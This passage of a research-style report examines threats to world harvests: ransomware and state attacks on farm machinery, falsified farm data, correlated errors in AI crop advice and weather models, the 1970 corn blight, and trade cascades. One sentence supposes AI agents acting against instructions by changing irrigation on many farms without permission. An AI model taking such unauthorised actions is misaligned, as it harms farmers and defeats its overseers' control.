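Victims have often found a fallback. Agromart, a Canadian supplier of seed and fertiliser, kept trading by working manually. In November 2026, a butcher in Athens whose refrigerator was heating up saved the meat after a technician regained control of the refrigerator in two hours. Farmers who lose satellite guidance can usually steer by hand, but those with a locked tractor need another machine, and spare machines would soon run out in a district where most farms had bought the same make.

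Several attacks have met one or two of these conditions, but none is known to have met all four. Asaf Tzachor, who led the 2022 catalogue of farm AI risks, suggested to D'Agostino that the attacks had not been catastrophic because farms had not yet given machines much autonomy. If he is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far will become less reassuring as driverless machines spread.

### What criminals and states want

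Ransomware groups have a reason to limit the damage they do, because they need victims to believe that payment will restore service. The disruption usually ends once the victim pays or recovers from its own backups. One international food company refused a $40 million demand in 2020 and restored its systems itself. An FBI notice, *Cyber Criminal Actors Targeting the Food and Agriculture Sector with Ransomware Attacks*, explains that criminals choose large firms because they can pay more and small ones because they may be easier to attack.

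Machinery vendors are also attractive targets for ransomware, since few companies would be under more pressure to pay than one whose customers could not plant. The criminals may misjudge how much damage they will cause. Even if they hand over a working decryption key on the day they are paid, the vendor could still need weeks to repair its systems.

A state may attack to cause damage rather than to make money. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the Russia-aligned group Sandworm used data-destroying software against Ukraine's grain sector in 2025, probably to weaken the economy. The victims could not pay to recover their files. France attributes the October refrigerator attack to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but has not publicly blamed Iran for the November wave. Iran routinely denies such operations. Sikorsky and Cicarelli (2026) argue in *Risks to NATO Food Security in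 the Age of Hybrid Threats* that food is an attractive target for states that want to cause economic harm and public distrust without starting an open war.

Most states also have a reason to avoid a worldwide harvest loss, because they buy food on the same market as their enemies. Iran imports millions of tonnes of maize a year, and China buys more than half of all traded soybeans. This reason is much weaker for Russia, the largest wheat exporter, which could earn more per tonne if rivals' crops failed. Leaders at war may also not think a season ahead, and an attack may spread beyond its target. The NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blame on the Russian military, also hit Russian companies.

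An extremist group might not be seeking a ransom or have a population to feed. Such groups have lacked the skill to attack several vendors at once, so the threat they pose depends heavily on how much of that skill they can buy or automate.

### Quiet changes to farm data

Farmers notice a locked tractor immediately, but they may not notice a false number in a planting map or sensor reading until harvest. An attack that falsifies this data could therefore continue through successive plantings in both hemispheres, without the usual need to coincide with one critical window. The harm could also outlast the attack's discovery, because correcting the data would not fix seed already sown at the wrong depth or make up for fertiliser never applied.

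One of the US Department of Homeland Security's scenarios for the sector is false data in farm sensor networks during planting and harvest. At least one real case involved tampering with settings, although it affected stored grain. In 2025 Canadian authorities reported that someone had remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a grain-drying silo (Daigle and Odd, *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

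The main weakness of quiet sabotage is that errors large enough to do much harm are visible. If a sprayer applies twice the intended dose, its tank empties early and scorched plants appear within days. A slight shortage of nitrogen may go unnoticed in maize, but it reduces the yield only slightly.

Even a very successful attack on fertiliser maps might cause only a moderate loss. Dealers' estimates suggest that 43% of American maize land gets variable-rate fertiliser. If false maps lowered the yield by 5% on all of it, the United States would lose about 2.2% of its maize and the world about 0.7%. To do this, the attacker would have to corrupt maps from many competing suppliers without any farmer, dealer or agronomist raising the alarm.

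None of the 30 entries in Kulkarni and colleagues' survey describes a crop lost to falsified data. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence than the lack of large outages, because farmers could easily blame such a loss on the weather.

### How AI changes attack and defence

Daigle and Odd point out that AI makes it cheaper to find exposed systems, understand technical manuals and adapt existing tools. They argue that small, scattered farms have therefore become worthwhile targets. If one attack in twenty ends with a farm paying $20,000, each attempt earns $1,000 on average. An attacker who spent $5,000 on skilled labour for each attempt would lose money, but one who spent $200 would make an average profit of $800.

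If costs fall that far, having many separate farms offers less protection. Attackers who once needed a vendor's central system to reach thousands of farms could attack them one by one, provided the machines shared a flaw. The speed of attacks also matters, because a critical window may last only days. Trend Micro's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* reports that some state-aligned groups now use partly autonomous AI tools that leave defenders much less time to respond, though the company sells security products. Cert-IST, a French incident-response centre, likewise says AI agents have progressed from assistants to autonomous operators.

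The refrigerator attacks of 2026 are a reason not to overstate AI's role in cyberattacks. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the French units were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, and British officials blamed known weaknesses. The equipment had been neglected for years, so attackers did not need AI to discover new weaknesses. AI could still help them repeat such attacks in more places.

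Defenders can use the same technology to find flaws before attackers do. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A vendor has an advantage because it knows its own code and can send one repair to every supported machine. It can also use AI to watch for unusual commands, such as an attempt from a dealer's account to lock hundreds of tractors in an hour.

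These advantages depend on the repair being installed on farm machines. Farmers have good reason to postpone updates during planting, when a faulty one could stop the machine, and attackers could strike in the meantime. AI also cannot deliver a repair to a control unit that its maker no longer supports. Tractors from the 1980s have no connection to attack, so the most exposed machines may be those that are new enough to connect to the internet but too old to receive updates.

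The largest vendors have the staff and money to use AI for defence, so it may help them as much as it helps their attackers. Small suppliers and farms have neither, so local attacks will probably increase faster than the risk of an attack that stops several major vendors in the same fortnight. The greater danger to the world harvest is a neglected component that all the major vendors bought from the same small supplier.

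## When AI systems make the same error on many farms

Bad advice from a single AI model may lead thousands of farms to plant too early or apply the wrong dose. As with falsified farm data, the machines keep running, and the loss may not appear until harvest.

### How a shared error reaches the crop

Models often share an error because they learned from the same data. For example, manufacturers revise a herbicide label when the permitted dose or the list of crops changes, but old versions remain online. Weed scientists who tested four chatbots for GROW's *Battle of the Bots* concluded that these outdated labels probably contributed to the chatbots' mistakes. A farmer who checks one chatbot against another could therefore get the same obsolete dose twice. That dose may be too low to kill the weeds or high enough to damage the crop.

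AI weather models could also share errors, because most of them learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) notes that ERA5's rainfall data have known shortcomings. Models from rival companies could learn the same wrong pattern of how a rainy season begins, and farmers who used different models could all plant in the wrong week.

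How much of the crop farmers can save depends on when they notice the problem.

| Wrong decision | First visible sign | What the farmer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planting before the rains have settled | Seedlings wilt within a few weeks | Sow again, if there is seed and time |
| Too little herbicide | Weeds survive after one or two weeks | Spray again while the weeds are small |
| Too little nitrogen | Leaves turn pale after several weeks, or yield is low | Add more until about flowering |
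| Too little water at flowering | Ears fill poorly | Almost nothing |
| A variety prone to a new disease | Disease appears in mid-season | Spray in some cases, otherwise change seed next year |

Farmers often discover a mistake by comparing their fields with their neighbours'. If one field yields 5% less than those around it, the farmer has reason to look for a cause. But if the whole district followed the same mistaken advice, all the fields look alike, and the farmers could repeat the mistake for several seasons.

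### The southern corn leaf blight of 1970

Long before they used AI, American farmers suffered a large loss because their crops shared a hidden component. To make hybrid maize seed, companies grow two lines side by side and let one fertilise the other. Crews used to pull the pollen-producing tassels off the plants that would bear the seed. Breeders then found a type of maize with sterile pollen, which made this work unnecessary. The trait came from the cytoplasm, the material around the cell nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. By 1970 about 85% of American hybrid maize carried this "Texas" cytoplasm. Farmers could choose among many hybrids from competing companies, but most of those hybrids shared it.

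Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, seldom did much damage in the United States before 1969, according to Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*. A new strain of the fungus then began to attack plants with Texas cytoplasm. Scientists had some warning. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that the strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. An account from the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2025) describes a trial of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, and the others were resistant. Farmers still planted the vulnerable seed in 1970.

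Officials were slow to see how much damage the blight was doing. On 1 August 1970 USDA was still predicting a record crop of 4.7 billion bushels, although the blight had already ruined maize across the south-east, according to Webgrower. A week later officials suggested that the disease could cut the harvest by 10%. Maize futures rose steeply on 14 August, after reports that the blight had reached Iowa.

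Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the national crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. Shike's higher figure of 25%, in *When the Corn Died*, is the share of the crop that the disease ravaged, and some of those fields would still have produced grain. The US loss equaled roughly 6% of the world's maize. The average price American farmers received rose about 15%, from $1.16 a bushel for the 1969 crop to $1.33 for the 1970 crop.

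*Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (agro.biodiver.se, 2012) compares each state's yield with the yield expected that year. It finds normal or good harvests in the northern and western Corn Belt, which partly offset the losses elsewhere.

Recovery took only one year because seed companies still had their old seed lines, which workers had to detassel by hand, and knew how to use them. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* credits the return to these lines with saving the next hybrid crop, even though the resulting hybrids performed less well. In 1971 farmers harvested a record 5.6 billion bushels, and the average price fell to $1.08 a bushel.

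### What the blight can teach about software

Buying seed from different companies did not protect maize farmers, because two hybrids could have different genes but the same cytoplasm. The closest parallel in AI is that two farm advice services can have different names, prices and designs but send their questions to the same language model. Ordinary trials also failed to reveal the maize's weakness, because Texas-cytoplasm maize yielded well until the new strain arrived. An AI model can likewise perform well for years before it has to handle a disease or a kind of weather missing from its training data.

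The fungus spread over several months and needed warm, damp weather, which helped to spare the north and west. A software company, by contrast, can send a faulty model to every customer on the same day, in any climate. It can also withdraw the model within hours, whereas the seed companies needed a winter to grow replacement seed. But withdrawing the model doesn't help farmers who have already sown a crop based on its output.

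Bad advice would also have to do much more damage per field than the blight did to cause the same national loss. If 85% of the maize was vulnerable and the national loss was 15%, the vulnerable fields lost about 18% of their yield on average. Even if every data-analysis service in the Purdue survey, together used on 31% of acres, gave the same bad advice, that advice would have to destroy nearly half the crop on that land to cause a 15% national loss.

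### When a more accurate algorithm gives worse results

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. The obvious danger is a rare shock like the blight. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions. In their main model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

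Two seed companies that each want exclusive rights to a new wheat variety could face the same problem. They draw lots for first choice among three varieties. Variety A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth nothing. A correct ranking is A, B, C, while a mistaken one puts A last. Each company's own expert is mistaken 20% of the time, independently of the other company's expert, and the algorithm is mistaken 5% of the time.

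| How the companies choose | Average value to each company |
|---|---|
| Both use their own experts | 7.80 |
| One uses the algorithm | 8.25 with the algorithm, 7.65 without |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.75 |

Each company does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Yet both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their own experts, because when the algorithm is mistaken, neither company picks the best variety. With separate experts, one company usually picks it even if the other's expert is mistaken.

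The harm in this example is less than 1%, and it is also modest in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two, total value falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The result also depends on firms competing for something that only one of them can have. Most farm decisions don't involve such competition, since one farmer's choice of planting date doesn't stop a neighbour from choosing the same one.

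Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about algorithmic monoculture, and they warn against relying on a quick analogy with crops. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. This is a good reply about hiring, but it does not apply to harvests, because the number of farms that have a good year is not fixed and a shared mistake can reduce it.

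Hedden and Raghavan more readily accept another criticism, that relying on a single algorithm wastes knowledge, because several different algorithms contain more information than one of the same quality. Combining the algorithms into one system could recover that knowledge and might work better than using them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical. Combining them would also help much less if they made the same mistakes.

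### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models choose the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. In one collection of 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

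A formula used by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how such overlap affects a farmer who asks for a second opinion:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates when judging whether false claims are true, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model errs 10% of the time, the other errs 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. Using measurements of models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With those correlations, both models would be wrong in 2.9% of cases if they were from the same family and 2.2% if they were from different families.

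Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps only a little. Halving both models' error rates would help more, reducing joint errors from 2.2% to about 1% if the correlation stayed the same. Better models should cause fewer shared errors overall, even if Kim and colleagues are right that a larger proportion of their errors will be shared.

Asking many models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

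These tests cover exam questions and law, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for farm advice. In a small comparison of chatbots' fertiliser plans, BISA, a South Asian agricultural research institute, found that the chatbots differed in how well they estimated the amount of each nutrient, but often omitted the same practice, splitting the fertiliser into several applications so that the crop can absorb more of it. Asking several chatbots might help a farmer spot a strange dose, but not a step that all of them leave out.

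### Tests of AI crop advice

Penn State Extension, the university's farm advisory service, asked eight language-model platforms ten questions about growing cucumbers, according to *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026). Even the best had "significant limitations", Vegetable Growers News (2026) reports. The researchers considered the platforms useful for identifying pests from photographs and for general guidance, but not yet reliable enough for choosing pesticides and doses. Ten questions about one crop are too few to estimate an error rate for farming as a whole.

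General-purpose models also tend to ignore location. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) warns that advice can be scientifically sound in one region and disastrous in another because soil, climate and regulations differ. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) lists wrong doses and banned pesticides among the dangers. A model trained mainly on American advice might do little harm in Iowa but mislead farmers across several African countries.

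Many specialised services try to avoid this by making the model consult a library of checked documents before it answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that share this general design but use different models. Preparing the documents takes a lot of work, so the developers discuss creating common libraries. That would make good advice cheaper, but a mistake in a common library could reach the customers of every service that used the library.

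AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could act against their instructions, for example by changing the irrigation on many farms without permission. No such case on a farm is publicly known. Recent tests such as *AgriGym* (2026) examine agents that advise farmers, who can reject bad advice before it affects a crop.

### AI weather models and record extremes

An AI weather model learns from past weather, so it may be less accurate in conditions more extreme than any in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind set in 2018 and 2020. The AI models were generally more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model in ordinary conditions but less accurate on records at almost every forecast range. They predicted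 too few records and underestimated their severity, and the error was larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

The study also found that the AI models tended to err on the same events, and the researchers suggest that their shared training data may be the cause. A farmer who compared several of these models before a record heatwave could have seen similar temperature forecasts that were all too low.

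Newer results are much more favourable to AI. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier test compared different kinds of forecast. The older AI models were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, while the physics-based model simulated a single possible outcome. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also found that AI models had more potential accuracy on record-breaking events when judged more fairly.

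Wessel and colleagues compared newer systems that produce an ensemble, or a set of possible forecasts. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of local heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still did better on measures that also count false alarms.

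Two researchers from the earlier study told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar limitations. Wessel and colleagues' results are good evidence against that for heat, but they cover only one year and do not include rainfall, which matters more for many planting decisions. They show how often each model misses a record, but not whether different models miss the same records.

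Failing to forecast record heat would usually add much less damage than the heat itself causes. A few days' warning could help a farmer irrigate before the heat arrives or harvest a ripe crop sooner, but it could do little for maize flowering in a dry field with no irrigation.

### India's monsoon forecasts

The largest test of shared AI advice so far took place in India in 2025, when the agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Many depend on rain, and the most dangerous mistake is to sow after an early shower but before a long dry spell, because the seeds germinate and the seedlings then die.

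*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from ECMWF, with a statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The statistical model updated the odds of the monsoon beginning as the season passed. In one region, historical dates alone gave a 9% chance that the monsoon would begin in the week after 26 June. If it had not begun by that date, the updated chance was 42%.

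The combined forecast worked better than any of its parts. The raw forecasts from Google's model were overconfident, and beyond one week the AI models alone did not reliably improve on what a farmer could infer from past seasons. In tests covering 2000–2024, the combined one-week forecast was about 15% better than the updated historical odds, as measured by the Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with what happened. Its advantage shrank at longer ranges but lasted for four weeks. Combining may have worked here, when majority voting failed in the legal test, because the rainfall records added a different kind of evidence.

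The 2025 season was hard to predict. The monsoon reached southern India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. Both AI models predicted the pause, and the messages gave farmers time to delay sowing.

Suppose the forecast had wrongly declared the late-May rain to be the start of the monsoon, and one in five recipients had sown a hectare earlier than they otherwise would have. If half of these fields had failed, India would have lost the seedlings on 3.8 million hectares, about 3–4% of the area it plants in the monsoon season. Most farmers with enough money for seed could have sown again, so the final loss of grain would have been much smaller. For a family without savings, the cost of the second sowing could still have been severe.

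The forecasts also made a uniform mistake less likely by giving probabilities instead of telling everyone to plant. Aitken and colleagues point out that a farmer with irrigation or another income may accept a 30% risk of a false start, while a farmer who depends entirely on the crop may not. An inaccurate probability can still mislead many farmers in the same way, but fewer of them will act at once. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes testing the messages with farmers, which matters because a probability helps only those who understand it.

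India's weather office launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That month the office forecast that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). The monsoon arrived late, under a developing El Niño (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*), and *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* describes how the delay shortened the sowing season. The forecast error is not evidence against the AI forecasts, because the office was issuing a Kerala date long before it had an AI model. Farmers elsewhere in India also had little reason to plant by the Kerala date, because it has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country.

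Google's model is due to be introduced in 30 countries within two years, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. The model may be too optimistic in one country and too cautious in another because their weather differs, so sharing it would not necessarily lead all 30 to the same error at once. Bad starting data is a more plausible cause of a shared error. Most AI weather models still begin from a physics-based estimate of current atmospheric conditions, so a serious fault in that estimate could distort forecasts for several continents. Forecasters would probably notice such a fault within days, well before farmers everywhere had finished planting.

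### When good advice moves everyone the same way

Shared advice can make harvests less stable even when it is correct. Suppose the farmers in a region can plant maize, which yields 9 tonnes per hectare in a wet season and 3 in a dry one, or sorghum, which yields 6 in a wet season and 5 in a dry one. They normally plant half their land with each. An accurate forecast gives an 80% chance of a wet season, so an AI service recommends maize to everyone.

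| What the region plants | Wet season | Dry season | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half maize, half sorghum | 7.5 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 6.8 tonnes |
| All maize | 9 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 7.8 tonnes |

The advice raises the average harvest by 15% but cuts the harvest in a dry season by 25%. The danger comes from all the farmers taking the same reasonable gamble on an accurate forecast. A drought forecast would have the opposite effect, because it would move farmers towards the steadier crop.

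Farms that follow the same advice on prices can make the same error in any weather. Suppose soybeans look more profitable than maize, but moving just 5% of the maize land to soybeans would remove the difference. A service that works out the best crop for each farm separately will advise all its customers to switch. If they farm 30% of the region's maize land and follow the advice, the maize harvest falls by 30%, and the extra soybeans lower the price that made switching attractive. The next year, the service may advise them all to switch back to maize.

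A service could avoid this by estimating how its own recommendations will change the total area planted. Only a large service, such as one that serves a third of a breadbasket region, needs to do this. Farmers already tend to make the same planting choices when they all react to last year's prices, so a service that estimated its effect well could make planting steadier than it is today.

### How far local differences break up shared errors

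The best reason to expect small losses from shared errors is that farms differ. Soils hold different amounts of water, sensors report different conditions and farmers don't always do what software recommends. Collis and colleagues describe AI services where half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they lacked the money or supplies. In a test described in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, researchers sometimes adjusted the AI's recommendations to fit local conditions, and many farmers still preferred advice from a human expert.

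These differences reduce the number of farms that follow bad advice, but they may not cancel its effect on the others. Suppose a model recommends 15% too little nitrogen everywhere, and local adjustments randomly raise or lower each farm's dose by up to 20%. Some farms will apply the right amount by luck, but the average across a million farms will still be 15% too low. Local information can correct the shared error only if it reveals it, for example if a leaf sensor detects a pale crop while there is still time to add fertiliser.

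Farmers can catch some AI errors more easily than others. A grower with thirty years' experience will probably reject an absurd planting date or a tenfold error in a dose. That experience helps much less with a new seed variety, an unfamiliar disease or weather that nobody in the district has seen before, and these are also the cases where AI models are most likely to lack good training data. Some machines leave little room for judgement. The driver of a camera-guided sprayer, for example, cannot check each decision about which plants to treat.

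## How a harvest loss spreads through trade and prices

A technical fault on distant farms would affect most people through the price and availability of food. How badly they suffered would depend on how much grain was in store and whether exporters kept selling. Grain prices have doubled after the world lost only a few per cent of a crop, but they rose much less after the record shortfall of 1988.

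### How one country's loss becomes another's shortage

An exporting country that loses part of its harvest usually keeps feeding its own people and livestock, so most of the loss comes out of its exports. Its customers use up their stocks, look for other sellers or make do with less. Their extra demand raises prices, and other exporters may restrict exports to keep food cheap at home, which leaves more importers short.

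In the hypothetical example below, country A is a large exporter, B mills imported wheat and exports some of it as flour, and C buys from both. None of them holds stocks. Amounts are in millions of tonnes of wheat.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Normal imports | 0 | 20 from A | 20 from A, 10 from B |
| Normal exports | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Normal consumption | 60 | 40 | 40 |
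| Supply after A cuts its exports | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Supply after B cuts its exports too | 60 | 40 | 30 |

Country A loses a tenth of its harvest, or 10 million tonnes. It protects its own consumers by cutting exports from 40 million tonnes to 30 million, so B and C each receive 5 million less. B makes up its shortage by selling 5 million less to C. C has no exports to cut, so it ends up 10 million short. The three countries together have lost 7% of their wheat, but C has lost 25%.

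The example uses the rules of a model from *International crop trade networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2019). A country with a shortage cuts its exports by the amount it lacks, or to zero if it exports less than that. Each customer loses the same proportion of its usual purchases from that country. The calculation repeats until no country with a shortage has any exports left to cut.

Türkiye is a real example of country B. *Import-Dependent Grain Processing Hubs* (Kurnaz, 2026) describes how Turkish mills import wheat free of tariffs if they export the flour, which has made the country the world's largest flour exporter. It exports 3–4 million tonnes of flour a year, made from 4–5 million tonnes of wheat. Its own wheat harvest varies from about 17 to 22 million tonnes, and in weak years does not cover both exports and domestic consumption. A poor harvest around the Black Sea could therefore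 cause a shortage in a country that buys only Turkish flour.

Stocks can stop the cascade, but their location matters. If A had 10 million tonnes in storage, it could cover its whole loss and keep exporting as usual. If B held that stock instead, it could cover its own shortage and keep selling flour, but C would still be 5 million tonnes short unless B agreed to sell its remaining 5 million.

Exports can fall much more steeply than production because most grain is used in the country that grows it. Only about 12% of the world's maize is exported. If exporters lose 1% of the world's maize, have no stocks and maintain their own consumption, exports fall by about 8%. At recent trade volumes, the same calculation gives about 4% for wheat, 2% for soybeans and 10% for rice.

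To add prices to the example, suppose consumption falls by 1% for every 5% rise in price. If people in all three countries paid the same price, each country would consume 7% less and the price would rise by about 36%. If A and B shield their consumers completely from the price rise, C has to cut its consumption by 25%, and the price it pays rises by about 125%.

Importing countries can push up the world price in a similar way. Martin, Nia and Vos (2025) point out in *Global Food Security Impacts of Extreme Weather Events* that many importers reduce tariffs when world prices rise. This keeps food cheaper for their own consumers, who go on buying about as much as before, so people elsewhere have to cut back further.

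### Models of the grain trade

Burkholz and Schweitzer applied their rules to trade in maize, wheat, rice and soybeans among 176 countries from 1992 to 2013. They reduced one country's supply at a time. In one set of tests, the reduction was 25% of the country's production or demand, whichever was larger. They found that the trade networks became more prone to cascades as more countries joined them. Asian and African countries were the most exposed, and rice was especially vulnerable to repeated export cuts.

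Some of the shortages appeared far from the original loss. When South Africa lost maize, the largest shortages were in Japan and South America. Mexico was badly affected when the United States lost a quarter of its maize, but not when the American loss was smaller. Japan faced a large shortage in both cases.

Puma, Bose and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the evolving fragility of the global food system*, simulated continental-scale failures of European wheat and Asian rice. Between 1992 and 2009, the number of trade connections for each crop doubled, and the poorest countries came to depend more on imports. The wheat failure reduced the staple food supply of the least developed countries by an average of 8.9% in the trade network of 1992–1996, and by 11% in that of 2005–2009. For the rice failure, the average loss rose from 8.2% to 14%. The median losses in the later period were only 5.7%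 for wheat and 5.2% for rice, so a few countries lost much more than the rest.

Neither model includes grain reserves. *Reserves and trade jointly determine exposure to food supply shocks* (Marchand, Carr and colleagues, 2016) added them and reached a more hopeful result. In its main simulations, each country in turn lost 20% of its cereal production. That country first used up to half of its reserves, then cut its consumption slightly, and passed on the rest of the loss by exporting less and importing more. Its trading partners then did the same.

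The average affected country had to reduce consumption in about 18 of these simulations with trade and reserves as they were around 1996, but in only seven with those of 2009. The number fell mainly because more countries held their own reserves, even though world reserves had shrunk from 26% to 19% of a year's production. When Marchand and colleagues gave each country in the 1996 network its 2009 ratio of reserves to supply, the number fell from about 18 to six.

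This result is compatible with that of Puma and colleagues. More trade helps a country survive its own bad harvest but also exposes it to failures abroad. In Marchand and colleagues' simulations, most of the countries that suffered substantially from foreign losses suffered more in the 2009 trade network than in the 1996 one. The four largest foreign shocks all began in the United States, and several Central American and Caribbean countries were among the most vulnerable. A fault confined to American farms could therefore cause serious shortages in countries whose farms had no automation.

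Marchand and colleagues simulated losses in only one country at a time, so most suppliers still had a normal harvest. Their model would probably underestimate the harm from a fault that hit several exporters together, because importers would have fewer countries to buy from.

Burkholz and Schweitzer justify leaving prices out of their model by arguing that people buy nearly as much staple food when it becomes more expensive. This is a fair reason to expect the model's quantities to be roughly right. It also makes prices very important, because even a small shortage requires a large price rise to bring demand down to supply, and poor households cannot afford it.

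*Assessing the resilience of global grain supplies* (Verschuur, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2026) models prices, stocks and trade between 177 countries. Importers can switch to new suppliers at an extra cost, and consumers buy less as prices rise. The researchers combined three shocks based on the events of 2022–2023. The first cut Ukraine's supply to 60% of normal and made Black Sea trade more expensive. The second applied the export and import bans that governments had used in those years. In the third, farmers paid three times as much for fertilizer and twice as much for diesel and pesticides. The researchers repeated the simulation with 54 different years of weather.

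The combined shock raised consumer prices by a median of 23% for soybeans, 40% for maize, 48% for rice and 52% for wheat. Consumption fell by 9% for wheat and 4–5% for the other three crops. In the worst weather, consumers' losses exceeded $600 billion in a single year.

Higher fuel and fertilizer prices caused most of the damage. The loss of Ukrainian supply and the trade bans had the smallest effects worldwide because most importers could buy elsewhere, though a few countries suffered badly. A machinery fault would not triple the price of fertilizer, so the 23–52% range is a poor guide to the effects of such a fault. But like a shared machinery fault, expensive fuel affects many producers at once and leaves importers with few unaffected suppliers.

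Moving from a typical weather year to the worst one often had a larger effect than adding the other shocks.

The table shows what each model includes.

| Model | Reserves | Prices | Switching between crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puma and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Marchand and colleagues | Yes | No | Treats all cereals as interchangeable |
| Burkholz and Schweitzer | No | No | No |
| Verschuur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

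Leaving out substitution between crops exaggerates the harm from losing a single crop, because livestock farmers can feed wheat instead of maize and some households can eat rice instead of bread. It also hides how a shortage of one crop raises the prices of the others. Even Verschuur and colleagues' model covers only a single year and leaves out speculation, food subsidies and any failure to rebuild stocks for the next season. They warn that real importers, especially poor countries with little bargaining power, may find it harder to change suppliers than the model assumes.

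### Price shocks since 1972

Grain prices have risen steeply four times in the past 55 years or so, under quite different conditions.

| Period | Output lost | Stocks beforehand | Trade policy | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | About 3% of world grain in 1972, and a further fall in 1974 | Moderate, after exporters had paid farmers to plant less | The Soviet Union bought huge amounts of American grain, and the United States briefly banned soybean exports | Wheat about tripled and rice rose even more |
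| 2007–08 | A few per cent of world wheat in 2006, but no loss of rice | The lowest in decades | Six of the 17 largest wheat exporters and four of the nine largest rice exporters restricted sales | Wheat and maize doubled and rice tripled |
| 2010–11 | About 5% of world wheat, including a third of Russia's crop | Low, though higher than in 2007 | Russia banned grain exports for nearly a year | Wheat about doubled |
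| 2022 | None worldwide, but Ukraine's supply fell by about 40% | Moderate, with prices already high | War blocked Ukraine's ports, and several countries restricted exports | Wheat rose by about 40% from January to May |

The size of the harvest loss explains little of the difference between these episodes. In 1988, the worst year in Jehn and colleagues' record, the average price American farmers received for maize rose by only about 30%, from $1.94 to $2.54 a bushel. The United States had more than half a year's supply of maize in storage when that harvest began, and it kept exporting.

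In 2007–08 the rice harvest was good, but wheat was becoming expensive and governments feared that rice would follow. India and Vietnam restricted exports, and importers rushed to buy what remained. According to the Center for Climate and Life's *Mapping Risks and Building Resilience, From Plot to Plate*, the crisis led to food riots in 13 African countries and parts of South-East Asia.

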